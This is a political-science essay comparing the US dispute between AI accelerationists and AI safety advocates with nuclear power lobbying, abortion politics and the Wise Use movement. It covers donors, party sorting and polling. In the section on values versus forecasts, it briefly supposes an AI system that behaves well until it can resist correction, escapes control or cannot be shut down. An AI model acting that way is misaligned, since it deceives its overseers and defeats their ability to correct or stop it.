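The American nuclear power industry once had a similar advantage and lost it. Bert Useem and Mayer Zald studied what happened next in *From Pressure Group to Social Movement* (1982). For most of the 1950s and 1960s, the industry had routine, easy access to government. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Companies knew which officials to approach, and those officials usually wanted nuclear power to succeed.

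Opponents of nuclear power attacked that arrangement in licensing hearings, in court, in state referendums and at construction sites. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1970s and soon abolished the joint committee. The industry now faced regulators who had no duty to promote it and politicians whose voters included opponents of nuclear power. It could no longer settle matters in private meetings and had to show that it had public support. Useem and Zald argue that an established interest turns to movement methods when its normal ones stop working.

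They describe two types of mobilisation. Within the industry, companies and professional networks recruited engineers and other employees who already believed in the technology and had jobs to protect. In communities, supporters formed citizens' groups and tried to reach people with no direct stake. The first type is easier because the employer already has a list of names, a meeting room and a payroll. The second influences politicians more, but a citizens' group that takes industry money looks like an industry front, while one that refuses it may lack the resources to do much.

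The AI industry is at an earlier stage. It has kept its access to the White House but has lost important fights elsewhere, as when the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state regulation, and it will face a Democratic Congress from January 2027. It has already partly lost access once. Andreessen and Horowitz objected to Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency, and they endorsed Trump in July 2024. They regained access by helping to change the government, a remedy that the nuclear industry did not find and that is much faster than building a popular movement.

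If the industry did need a movement, both types of mobilisation would be difficult. AI companies can't count on their engineers as much as nuclear companies generally could, since employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC in one quarter of 2026. Community support looks weaker still, given the results of November's local votes on data centres. The industry's best potential recruits are probably its users, who far outnumber the people who worked in nuclear power, though even people who use a chatbot every day may want the government to inspect the company that makes it.

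### Nuclear power as a warning

Accelerationists argue that nuclear power was a safe and nearly carbon-free technology that fearful people stifled, and that the same could happen to AI. Andreessen's manifesto calls the failure to deploy nuclear power widely perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime, and blames the precautionary principle. It adds that President Nixon wanted a thousand American reactors by 2000. The country built little more than a tenth of that number and kept burning coal, whose air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

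The argument has some force, because caution can cause deaths that nobody counts at the time, but its account of why reactor construction stopped is too simple. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had forecast. Interest rates and building costs rose, and utilities were cancelling reactors years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. France also had a large anti-nuclear movement in the 1970s, yet its government built dozens of reactors. An accelerationist can answer that changing safety rules caused some of the American cost increases and that public fear encouraged those rules. That is partly right, but fear would still be only one of several causes.

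Whether the comparison applies to AI depends on the size of the risk. Engineers could estimate the damage from a reactor accident, and even a very bad one would leave most of the world unharmed. Safety advocates fear an AI system that people could not shut down or recover from. If they are right, avoiding that outcome justifies losing some benefits to delay. Otherwise, Andreessen's warning is a serious one. We cannot tell from the nuclear record who is right, because it contains no case of the kind of harm safety advocates fear. AI also does not seem stifled so far, since companies have steadily released larger models.

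### Whether donors built the AI safety movement

Critics say that rich donors created the appearance of public concern about AI safety, and the movement's supporters make the same charge against accelerationists. The charge against the safety movement has a factual basis. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, financed much of the early research and advocacy. It also supported a programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices. Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and its employees have since become major funders of the electoral campaign. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups donors from both camps together as industry insiders who gave more than $180 million before the midterms. Some observers suspect that the larger laboratories welcome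 rules because rules would burden smaller competitors.

Part of the AI safety movement is older than this money. The New Atlantis dates MIRI's work on the risks of AI to 2005 and describes a small community of bloggers and researchers that the technology industry treated as a harmless curiosity for years. The community's members held their beliefs long before they could make careers of them. Donors later turned this subculture into a professional field with offices, salaries and lobbyists, much as money from Andreessen and others turned accelerationist ideas into a political network.

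If the largest donors on both sides stopped giving, Leading the Future would mostly disappear, although AI companies would still lobby for themselves and e/acc's admirers would keep posting. Public First would also shrink drastically, and many safety research groups would close. PauseAI and the older online communities would survive, but they are small. The AI safety movement therefore has only a somewhat stronger base of committed people. The largest group of ordinary citizens in the dispute is probably the opposition to data centres, and many of them have no view about human extinction.

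Each camp has reacted to the other at different times. E/acc began as a reaction to the ideas of AI safety and effective altruism, ten months before the pause letter made safety a prominent public demand. The manifesto and the industry's campaign against state laws came after safety advocates began to influence governments, which fits the theory that signs of success provoke opposition. In elections, the safety camp was the one reacting, as Public First organised in response to Leading the Future. Safety advocates would add that their entire movement is a reaction to companies that were already building powerful AI.

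### An industry lobby with an ideology and an ally

The evidence suggests that accelerationism in 2026 is mainly an industry lobby. A few investors and executives supply most of its electoral money, its advertisements rarely ask the public to support its cause, and there is no sign of a large body of volunteers. The lobby draws beliefs from e/acc and the manifesto, and some of its funders clearly hold them sincerely, so they are not merely protecting an investment. The administration gives the lobby power that it could not have bought. The whole network still counts as a countermovement, because the definition does not require a mass following.

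This makes the tobacco industry a closer comparison for now than the abortion conflict, in which both sides could rely on large numbers of committed people. The accelerationist camp could also change quickly. If it lost the White House in 2028, its funders would face the same choice as nuclear companies in the 1970s, between paying to regain political access and building public support. Paid organisers among AI users, construction workers or towns that depend on data centre taxes would be an early sign that they had chosen to build public support, and Wise Use would then become the more useful precedent.

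## Abortion politics: opposed values and party loyalty

The American abortion conflict has large numbers of committed supporters on each side, which accelerationism so far lacks. This makes it a poor guide to who is fighting over AI, though it may be more useful for judging how long the fight could last. The abortion conflict has lasted partly because the two sides' values leave little room for compromise, and partly because each side gradually became aligned with one political party. Both could also happen with AI, even if one camp remained mostly a lobby.

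### Before Roe

In the early 1960s almost every state banned most abortions. Doctors, lawyers, ministers and family planning advocates began the campaign to change those laws, and feminists joined them. They lobbied, sued and helped women get abortions. Clergy referred women to people who would perform abortions, and in Chicago a feminist group known as Jane performed them itself. Staggenborg argues that this mix of tactics and allies was critical to the movement's success when it had no strong organisations. Several states loosened their laws, and in 1970 the first freestanding abortion clinic opened in New York.

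The parties had not yet taken sides. Republican governors, including Ronald Reagan in California, signed most of the early liberalising laws, according to Arc's *When Being Pro-Life Did Not Mean Being Conservative*. Barry Goldwater, the country's leading conservative senator, supported abortion rights. Catholics and a few mainline Protestants led the opposition, and their politics were often well to the left of the Christian Right that later joined them. Evangelicals had mixed views, and very few belonged to an anti-abortion organisation.

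The conflict over abortion was already escalating before the Supreme Court decided *Roe* in 1973. Greenhouse and Siegel (2011), in *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade*, question the common view that the Court is to blame for the later conflict and that the states would have reached a settlement if it had ruled more narrowly. They see the Court as one of several actors, and not the most important. *Roe* gave opponents a single national target, which probably changed the shape of the conflict, but a narrower ruling might not have prevented it.

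### Moves and responses from 1973 to 1992

After *Roe*, anti-abortion groups asked Congress for a constitutional amendment banning abortion. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters of the states. They came closest in 1983, when a milder amendment that would only have overturned *Roe* failed in the Senate, with 49 votes for and 50 against.

They had more success with spending bills, which need only a simple majority. In 1976 Congress passed the Hyde Amendment, which stopped Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, from paying for abortions unless the woman's life was in danger. Abortion remained legal, but many poor women had to pay for one themselves. Abortion-rights groups took up public funding as a new cause.

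The two movements also fought in the courts and outside clinics. In 1983 the Supreme Court reaffirmed *Roe* and struck down most state and local restrictions. In the late 1980s the anti-abortion campaign Operation Rescue blockaded clinics to keep patients out, and from 1993 a few opponents of abortion murdered doctors and clinic staff. The blockades brought new people into the abortion-rights movement, because volunteers could defend a local clinic or escort patients to the door without needing a lawyer or lobbyist.

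By the late 1980s, both sides understood that the membership of the Supreme Court mattered more than almost anything else. In 1987, abortion-rights and civil rights groups helped defeat the nomination of Robert Bork, who opposed abortion. Two years later, in *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, the Court allowed important state restrictions and seemed to invite a direct challenge to *Roe*. When that challenge came in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, the Court kept a right to abortion but let states restrict it as long as they placed no "undue burden" on women. Both movements declared defeat and kept fighting in state legislatures over what counted as a burden.

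Meyer and Staggenborg studied these years systematically in *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics* (2008), combining historical accounts with their *New York Times* data for 1959 to 1996. They described each movement's strategy by its venues, tactics and demands. For example, a blockade to close a clinic for a day differs in all three from a lawsuit against a waiting period. They tracked these choices over time to infer the strategy of a whole movement, even though no single leader had set it. They found that both political opportunities and the opposing movement's actions affected strategy.

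Those two influences are hard to separate because activists on both sides respond to the same opportunities. If both movements turn to state legislatures after a ruling like *Webster*, they may be responding to each other or to the ruling itself. Newspaper data are also skewed, since reporters are more likely to cover a blockade than a quiet meeting with a legislator. The study is therefore better evidence that the movements adjusted to each other than of how much each adjustment mattered.

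### Dobbs and the ballot measures

During Donald Trump's first term, the Senate confirmed three Supreme Court justices who opposed *Roe*. Legislators in several states banned abortion from about six weeks of pregnancy, hoping the Court would use one of the bans to overturn the precedent. The Court overturned *Roe* in June 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, a case about Mississippi's fifteen-week ban.

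After losing its main venue, the abortion-rights movement soon turned to ballot measures. In August 2022, voters in traditionally Republican Kansas rejected by a large margin an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In Ohio the next year, activists visited 200,000 homes and made more than 700,000 phone calls to win a constitutional right to abortion. Ballot measures suited the movement because a voter could support abortion rights and still vote for Republican candidates.

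Missouri banned nearly all abortions on the day of *Dobbs*, but in November 2024 its voters approved a right to abortion until the fetus can survive outside the womb. In November 2026 they rejected a new ban that opponents had put on the ballot. On the same day, Virginia added abortion rights to its constitution, and Nevada approved a similar amendment for the required second time. But Idaho kept its near-total ban after the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints gave $1 million to the campaign against lifting it, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026).

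The legality of abortion in the United States now depends largely on the state. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 13 states banned nearly all abortions, eight set limits of twenty weeks or less, and 29 were at least as permissive as before *Dobbs*. The anti-abortion movement won its central legal demand, but the number of abortions nationwide has risen slightly since 2022, largely because women can take pills at home.

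Public opinion also moved towards the side that had lost. For a quarter of a century before 2022, majorities told Gallup that abortion should be legal in few circumstances or none. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, by Hogenboom-Jones, reports that in May 2026, 48% wanted it legal in all or most circumstances and 49% in few or none.

### Values that leave little to trade

Suppose a legislature proposes to allow abortion until fifteen weeks and ban it afterwards. People who believe an embryo is a person with rights will object that the bill still permits the great majority of abortions, and people who believe the decision belongs to the pregnant woman that it takes the decision away from anyone who needs an abortion later. Each side may accept the bill for now because the alternative is worse, but neither has a reason to treat it as final.

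New facts rarely help resolve the dispute over abortion. Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, calls the issue "moral, not technical" and says opinions about it are not very sensitive to expert testimony. A study of the safety of abortion pills may matter in court, but even a perfectly safe pill would not satisfy someone who objects to abortion itself. In the surveys Adams analysed, public support for legal abortion stayed almost constant from 1972 to 1994, while opinion on military spending, race and the environment changed considerably.

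Most people are less absolute than the movements. Hartig and colleagues asked survey respondents how well two statements described their views, one that the decision to have an abortion should belong solely to the pregnant woman and one that an embryo is a person with rights. A third of adults said that both described their views at least somewhat well, so many voters would probably accept a compromise. The people who staff the movements' organisations, donate and vote in primaries are less likely to accept one.

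### How the parties sorted

Party sorting occurs when supporters of each side of an issue gather in opposing parties. Adams traced it in Congress through 176 recorded votes on abortion from 1973 to 1994. During the 1970s the parties differed only moderately, and until 1979 Republican senators split in about the same proportion as House Democrats. By the end of the period, more than 80% of Democrats were voting for abortion rights and a similar share of Republicans were voting against them.

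Few members of Congress changed their minds about abortion. Most voted the same way more than 90% of the time, whatever the details of the bill, so the parties must have changed mainly as new members replaced old ones. Adams suggests that Republican candidates gained a small advantage from opposing abortion, as Democrats did from supporting abortion rights. With about 470 seats up for election every two years, even a small advantage accumulates, and it grows as activists move to the party where they are more welcome. Interviews by David Brady and Edward Schwartz support this account for the Senate. Brady and Schwartz found that anti-abortion groups mobilised in Republican primaries against candidates who favoured abortion rights.

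Karol and Thurston's *From Personal to Partisan* reports that members of the California State Assembly at first divided over abortion by religious denomination and only later by party. Some sitting members changed their positions during that shift. The replacement of old members by new ones explains much of the sorting among politicians, though probably less of it in some legislatures than in Congress.

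Ordinary voters divided along party lines over abortion later than their representatives did. Until the late 1980s, Republican voters were on average more supportive of abortion rights than Democratic voters, even though the parties' members of Congress voted the opposite way. Among the people most opposed to abortion, Democrats led Republicans by 35 percentage points in 1972, but Republicans led by 18 points in 1992.

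These figures come from surveys that questioned different people each year, so they cannot show whether anyone changed party because of abortion. *Do Abortion Attitudes Lead to Party Switching?* (Killian and Wilcox, 2008) used surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. Over periods of up to four years in the 1990s and early 2000s, anti-abortion Democrats were more likely than other Democrats to become Republicans, but Republicans who supported abortion rights seldom left their party. In a group born in the late 1940s, people moved in both directions between 1982 and 1997. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman found that people who cared a lot about abortion tended to change their party, while people who cared less adopted their party's view.

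Researchers disagree about who led the process. Adams thinks politicians did, because Democrats in Congress became more supportive of abortion rights when Democratic voters were still less supportive than Republican voters. O'Brian, in *Before Reagan* (2019), gives voters a larger role. By 1970, people who opposed abortion already tended to hold conservative views on civil rights, feminism and the Vietnam War. Racial conservatives and military hawks had joined the Republican coalition before abortion became a party issue, so Republican politicians had an incentive to oppose abortion rights once it did. The two accounts are compatible if O'Brian explains why Republicans came to oppose abortion and Adams explains how the division then spread.

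Ziegler (2015) shows that the anti-abortion movement argued internally about whether its natural allies were on the left or the right, and that victories in court helped settle the argument in favour of the right. So a movement's own choice of venue can also influence which party it aligns with.

The conflict had lasted some fifteen years before voters sorted into parties by their views on abortion, so party loyalty among the public cannot have sustained it in that period. Opposed values and reversible laws were enough to sustain it. Sorting made later policy swings larger, because a party that wins an election can now deliver much of what one movement wants. *Dobbs*, for example, depended on a Republican president and Senate choosing justices whom the anti-abortion movement trusted.

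A movement that gains this access comes to depend on a party that has other priorities. After the votes of November 2026, Kristan Hawkins of the anti-abortion group Students for Life blamed Republican leaders who refused to fight abortion, and Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council called the party complacent. But neither has another party to turn to while Democratic politicians so firmly support abortion rights.

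### Whether the AI camps disagree about values or forecasts

Much of the dispute between AI safety advocates and accelerationists is about what will happen. Both sides say they want people to live longer and better lives. Suppose two people who both want to save as many lives as possible agree that delaying advanced AI by a year would cause a million deaths, because new medicines would arrive later, and that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The first thinks the delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, so she expects it to save 80 million lives and supports it. The second thinks it would reduce the chance by one in a million, so he expects it to save 8,000 lives and opposes it.

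No estimate of this kind would reconcile the two sides on abortion, but evidence could in principle change people's minds about AI. The case for a pause would weaken if companies ran systems far more capable than today's for many years without losing control of them, and the case for rapid development would weaken if an AI system escaped control and killed many people. People who mainly want to know how dangerous AI is should respond to such events, which gives the AI dispute a possible way to end that the abortion conflict lacks.

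However, that evidence may be ambiguous or slow to arrive. Some safety advocates expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is strong enough to resist correction, so years of good behaviour would reassure them less than it would accelerationists. Accelerationists could blame a serious accident on one company's poor engineering and argue that better AI is the remedy. The most decisive evidence for the safety camp's forecast would be a catastrophe so severe that nobody could act on the evidence afterwards.

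Values also matter more than the calculation suggests. People may agree that the risk is 1% and disagree about whether a company may impose it on everyone else. They may also give different weight to the interests of future generations or the freedom to build. A few followers of effective accelerationism would welcome a future in which machines replace humans, and people who do not mind human extinction would not be persuaded by a forecast of it. Most voters do not hold that view, so the public dispute is probably more about risk and trust than about ultimate values.

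The parties could still take opposing sides on AI. Environmental policy also rests heavily on technical evidence, and American voters polarised over it anyway. In the theory that Adams tested on abortion, Edward Carmines and James Stimson say that an issue can transform the parties only if it cuts across existing party lines, remains prominent for years and is "easy", meaning that people can form an opinion without expert knowledge. Local data centres and the fear of losing jobs to AI are easy issues in this sense, but licensing rules for the most advanced models are not. If the parties divide over AI, they may do so through the easy issues, with rules on catastrophic risk becoming partisan as a side effect.

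### AI regulation and party in the polls

Voters in both parties want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little, including 53% of Republicans. Two polls by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found even more agreement on particular policies. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) and the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* report the results. The table below compares these findings with the parties' views on abortion.

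| Percentage who agree | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases (2007) | 63 | 39 | 24 | Hartig and colleagues |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases (January 2026) | 84 | 36 | 48 | Hartig and colleagues |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most circumstances (May 2026) | 75 | 15 | 60 | Hogenboom-Jones |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
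| Government should formally review the most advanced models before release | 76 | 64 | 12 | Miami Herald |
| AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88 | 83 | 5 | Tech.co |
| Developers must run safety tests before release | 72 | 72 | 0 | Tech.co |

Wording affects all of these numbers. The two abortion polls of 2026 differ by 21 points among Republicans, probably in part because Gallup offers "legal in only a few circumstances" as an answer, which many people who oppose most abortions can choose. Questions about AI safety often omit the tradeoffs, and few people would reject a guaranteed off switch if it had no downside. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll that included a tradeoff, asking voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority still chose the rules. Republicans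 were more opposed to regulation than Democrats were, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it.

The largest partisan gap on AI, 24 points, equals the gap on abortion in 2007. The questions are too different for the match to mean much, but abortion shows that a moderate gap between the parties can double in twenty years. Almost all of the change on abortion since 2007 has come from Democrats, who became much more supportive of legal abortion while Republicans barely moved, so one party can produce most of the polarisation by itself.

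Trust in the regulator already depends on party. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of all adults, according to the Pew Research Center. Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become the more sceptical party by February 2026. Many Democrats seem to want stricter rules but to doubt the administration that would have to enforce them. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, Republicans may well become the more sceptical party again.

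Each party is also divided. The Republican White House favours light regulation, but about half of Republican voters want more. Some Republican legislators, such as Doug Fiefia in Utah, have defied the White House and survived politically. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, so nearly every Republican senator voted against the accelerationists' main demand. Democratic voters are more united than their politicians. For example, Gavin Newsom, a Democratic governor, vetoed the strictest state bill on AI safety.

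Views on AI regulation differ by age as well as by party. In a 2026 survey reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, 84% of voters aged 65 or over said it was urgent for the government to address AI regulation, compared with 69% of those under 30. Both parties need older and younger voters, so an age divide is harder to turn into a party divide.

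### What would follow from sorting

If the parties take opposing sides on AI, the abortion conflict suggests that policy will swing with elections and the dispute will continue. Presidents would cancel their predecessors' orders, as Trump cancelled Biden's in January 2025. State laws would differ widely depending on which party governed. The party out of power would promise to restore what it had lost, and each side would have a reason to wait for the next election instead of compromising.

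If the AI safety movement aligned with a party, it would probably choose the Democrats, because their voters favor regulation more than Republican voters do and Republicans hold the White House. The movement would gain allies who could pass laws whenever Democrats governed. But it would lose many of the Republicans who now agree with it, and Democratic leaders could neglect it once it could no longer turn to Republicans, much as Hawkins says Republican leaders have neglected opponents of abortion.

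Members of Congress took roughly fifteen years after *Roe* to sort by party on abortion. At that pace, counting from the 2023 pause letter, the parties would be far apart on AI by the late 2030s. It could happen sooner, because the parties are more disciplined than they were in the 1970s and a president has already taken a clear position. It could also happen more slowly, because both AI camps are deliberately supporting politicians in both parties. Leading the Future and Public First each maintain separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans, whereas abortion activists gathered in one party or the other.

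If the parties do not take opposite sides on AI, the analogy gives much less reason to expect a stalemate. A law passed with support from both parties would be more likely to survive a change of majority, because the new majority would include people who had voted for it. Evidence about AI's dangers would also be more likely to change minds if accepting it did not feel like joining the other party. But Congress might still fail to act on a policy that voters in both parties support. Those voters may choose candidates for other reasons, which leaves an organised lobby room to block the policy. The outcome would then depend more on money and access to legislators than on values, so abortion would be the wrong precedent.

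The AI dispute currently looks less divided by party than abortion is today, but more so than abortion was in 1973, when no president had adopted either side's programme. A change is likely to appear first in primaries. Anti-abortion groups reshaped the Republican Party partly by making it harder for candidates who disagreed with them to win nominations. If Republicans who favour AI regulation begin to lose primaries because of that position, Congress could divide along party lines while most voters in both parties still want the same rules.

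## Environmentalism and Wise Use: industry money and local grievance

American politicians divided by party over the environment, as they did over abortion, but in this case the opponents of environmental law included companies with a lot of money at stake. In the late 1980s, the Wise Use movement combined that money with the anger of loggers, ranchers and miners in the rural West. AI companies already have the money. Whether they could build a similar movement depends on who would lose their livelihoods if AI slowed down, and whether those people outnumber the people who would welcome a slowdown.

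### The Sagebrush Rebellion

The federal government owns about half the land in Alaska and eleven other western states, including 86% of Nevada. For generations it let ranchers, loggers and mining companies use much of this land cheaply. The Wilderness Act of 1964 closed some of it to most development. The House passed the act 373 to 1, partly because its supporters let grazing continue and mostly chose land with little commercial value. In the 1970s new laws and lawsuits forced federal agencies to consider protecting over 200 million more acres, and western opposition grew quickly.

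The result was the Sagebrush Rebellion, a campaign from the late 1970s to transfer federal land to the states. Several legislatures passed laws claiming the land, but none tried to enforce them. The news site Searchlight New Mexico recounts a story from John Leshy, then a lawyer at the Interior Department. When Nevada's attorney general asked for a meeting, the department expected him to demand the land. Instead, he wanted a promise that Nevada's counties would keep receiving the payments they got because the land was federal.

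Ronald Reagan backed the rebellion in his 1980 campaign and made one of its allies, James Watt, his interior secretary. But when the administration proposed selling 35 million acres, ranchers objected because new owners might shut out their cattle. Watt also unintentionally helped environmental groups, which portrayed the rebellion as a land grab by big companies. Membership of the Wilderness Society and the Sierra Club roughly doubled between 1979 and 1983, the year Watt resigned. Reagan went on to sign more wilderness bills than any other president.

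### From Reno to 1,500 groups

Ron Arnold, a former Sierra Club member, thought industry was making its case badly. The Western States Center, a research group in Oregon that opposed him, traces his strategy to articles he wrote for a logging magazine in 1979 and 1980. He advised timber companies to pay for citizens' groups and let those groups speak for them. He later told executives that "citizen's groups have credibility and industries don't."

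In August 1988 Arnold held a conference in Reno, Nevada, to bring such groups together. More than 200 organisations and individuals attended or supported it, according to *Arnold and Gottlieb Publish The Wise Use Agenda* (Brick, 2023). They included the timber companies Boise Cascade and Louisiana-Pacific, associations of ranchers and miners, off-road vehicle clubs and the National Rifle Association. The following year Arnold's publishing house released *The Wise Use Agenda*, edited by his colleague Alan Gottlieb. Its 25 goals included logging the last ancient forests, drilling for oil in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, opening national parks to mining and removing protection from species such as the California condor. Arnold took the name "wise use" from Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the US Forest Service, who used it to mean careful conservation. Arnold admitted that he liked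 the phrase because it was vague and fit in headlines.

Arnold's *Wise Use* (1996) sets out beliefs that readers of Andreessen's manifesto would recognise. He argued that people learn only by trial and error, that environmentalists' fear of error prevents learning, and that human imagination can make the earth's resources "virtually infinite". He was also frank about what the new groups had achieved: environmentalists were used to fighting profit-seeking companies, and now they faced other nonprofits.

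*Denialism* (Brulle, 2020) reports that the Wise Use movement grew from an estimated 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995. Many of these groups copied environmentalists' methods by holding rallies, circulating petitions and bringing crowds to public hearings. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, found that some companies helped with recruitment by putting the groups' leaflets in workers' pay envelopes.

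Wise Use lawyers wrote ordinances for rural counties that required federal agencies to adapt environmental rules to local "custom and culture". Environmentalists defeated one of these in court in 1994 by arguing that federal law overrides county law. The lawyers also promoted a broad theory of "takings". Suppose a family buys land for $100,000, and a rule protecting wetlands then reduces its value to $20,000. Under the theory, the government has taken $80,000 from the family and must repay it. Such payments would make many environmental rules too expensive to keep. But Brick counts more than thirty takings cases in 1994, of which landowners won two.

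Some lawsuits, known as SLAPPs ("strategic lawsuits against public participation"), targeted critics. A developer might sue residents for defamation after they criticised a project at a hearing. Even if the developer expected to lose, the residents would have to pay a lawyer, and their neighbours would learn what speaking out could cost. A few activists went much further. *"Wise Use" in the White House* (Helvarg, 2004) describes death threats, arson and shootings, though *Life, Liberty and the Pursuit of Resourcism* (Boston, 1998) cites another journalist's finding that threats were far more common than direct violence.

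### Whose movement it was

Helvarg and other critics think industry directed Wise Use and used its members to conceal that role. Their best evidence concerns People for the West!, a group that defended an 1872 law under which mining companies could buy public mineral land for as little as $2.50 an acre. Companies supplied about 96% of the group's $1.7 million budget in 1992, according to researchers at the Audubon Society, an environmental group. In 1993, twelve of the thirteen board members of the parent organisation of People for the West! were mining executives. People for the West! later claimed 30,000 members, but at $5 each they would have contributed only $150,000 a year.

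Industry money probably also influenced which grievances the movement took up. Brick attributes most of the timber industry's job losses to new machinery. Timber companies were also exporting logs that American mills could have sawn. Wise Use groups seldom complained about either practice and blamed environmentalists instead.

McCarthy (2002), in *First World political ecology*, objected to treating the Wise Use movement as nothing more than corporate power. He knew about the industry money. Encyclopedia.pub, an online reference work, cites his study for a list of funders that includes Chevron, Exxon and General Motors. But his research in the rural West also found what he called a moral economy, a shared view of who is entitled to live from a resource. Supporters believed that federal land existed mainly for the benefit of nearby communities, and that those communities needed logging, grazing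 and mining to stay healthy. They wanted to keep earning a living from that work, so the offer of a job in a tourist hotel did not address their complaint. They also resented condescension from environmentalists, several of whom told McCarthy that only stupid people who could not cope with change stayed on the ranch.

The economic side of the grievance was real too. *Discourse and Realities Around Common Property Resources*, a preliminary paper by Rangan and Bode from the mid-1990s, examines Oregon, where the federal government owns just over half the land. The government shares timber revenue with the counties, and in the 1980s two of them got nearly half their income from it. A logging ban could therefore put a county's teachers and road crews out of work as well as its loggers. Interviews cited in the paper also show that many loggers disliked the big timber companies and had not simply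 adopted their employers' opinions.

Rangan and Bode also give a reason to doubt the movement's size. A report for the Wilderness Society found that many local groups supposedly belonging to Wise Use had never heard of it, thought it irrelevant or wanted nothing to do with it. The figure of 1,500 groups may therefore include many that would have rejected the label.

Both accounts are right about different things. The budgets show who paid for the organisations and probably who chose their priorities, while the evidence from Oregon explains why people came to the rallies. Loggers' job losses were real, even if they were wrong about the cause.

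### Why money alone did less

The Sagebrush Rebellion also had industry support, so comparing it with Wise Use gives some idea of what the local groups added. Environmental organisations had confidently opposed Watt, a cabinet secretary with friends in the mining business, and gained members. A picture of a logger's family at a march was much harder to attack. The organisations had no comparable surge in membership when they opposed Wise Use, and leaders of the Wilderness Society worried privately that they were losing "hearts and minds" in the rural West.

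Washington state provides two examples of industry money without a convincing grievance. In 1992 Ann Anderson, a candidate for the office that manages state land, outspent her opponent almost three to one, with substantial backing from timber companies. She lost, partly because her opponent made an issue of that backing. Three years later, developers and timber companies spent $1.5 million supporting a strict takings law that was put to a public vote. They advertised the story of an elderly couple who supposedly could not build or even walk on their own land. Environmentalists discovered that no such restriction existed and that the couple, who had paid $13,000 for the land, were trying to sell it for $400,000. Labour unions joined the campaign against the law, and 60% of voters rejected it. The American Prospect's account comes from an opponent of Wise Use, but the result of the vote is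 not in doubt.

Wise Use began to decline in 1995, when Timothy McVeigh, who had links to the militia movement, bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City. Some Wise Use activists had allied with militias, and Helvarg writes that much of industry withdrew its backing after the bombing. Some activists kept campaigning. Early in George W. Bush's presidency, they opposed a likely candidate for interior secretary whom they considered too friendly to conservationists, and Bush chose Gale Norton, who had begun her career at a Wise Use law firm. In 2004 a veteran of the movement helped delay a Senate vote on an oceans treaty that the White House and oil companies supported, which suggests that the movement was more than a front for industry.

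Other activists moved into the opposition to climate policy. Several national Wise Use groups joined industry coalitions against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. Brulle says that the conservative movement then absorbed Wise Use, and that its people and ideas passed into the Tea Party, a populist movement against government spending, and Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that the billionaire Koch brothers funded. Because conservative donors replaced some of the lost industry money, this history is not evidence that local anger would have survived without funding. It does suggest that a campaign is easier to revive under a new name if it had committed activists and not only paid lobbyists.

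### Old laws that nobody could repeal or replace

Twenty years after the Reno conference, Congress had not enacted any of the Agenda's 25 goals. It did open the Arctic refuge to oil leasing in 2017, as part of a tax bill. Environmentalists kept their main laws but found it very hard to win new ones. *American Environmental Policy, 1990-2006*, Anderson's review of a book by the political scientists Christopher McGrory Klyza and David Sousa, counts 22 major environmental laws between 1964 and 1980. *Environmental stalemate?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by 2008 Congress had passed only three marginally important reforms since amending the Clean Air Act in 1990. Later exceptions include the large climate subsidies of 2022, many of which Congress cut back in 2025.

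Environmental policy kept changing despite deadlock in Congress. In Scholars Strategy Network's *Beyond Gridlock in American Environmental Policy*, Klyza and Sousa describe five ways around it: state laws, clauses in budget bills, court rulings, regulations from the president's agencies and voluntary agreements with business. For example, a clause in a 1995 spending bill exempted some logging from many environmental requirements, and a later regulation closed other forest land by banning roads. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the existing Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, which let the government regulate them without a new law.

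Klyza and Sousa think this deadlock favoured environmentalists, because the strong laws of the 1970s stayed in force and slowly pushed policy in their direction. The review in Issues in Science and Technology objects that slow drift cannot stop climate change. Both can be right, since an old law may protect a river well but do little about a problem its drafters did not have in mind.

Meanwhile, the parties moved further apart on the environment. In 1973 Democrats in Congress supported the environmental side in 56% of votes and Republicans in 27%. By 2004 the figures were 86% and 10%. Wise Use probably helped to deepen this division but cannot have started it, since the gap was already large in 1973, fifteen years before the Reno conference. In 1994 Republican candidates across the West campaigned against what they called a "War on the West", and Wise Use groups urged their members to vote.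 Washington state elected seven Republicans and two Democrats to the House that year, compared with one Republican and eight Democrats in 1992.

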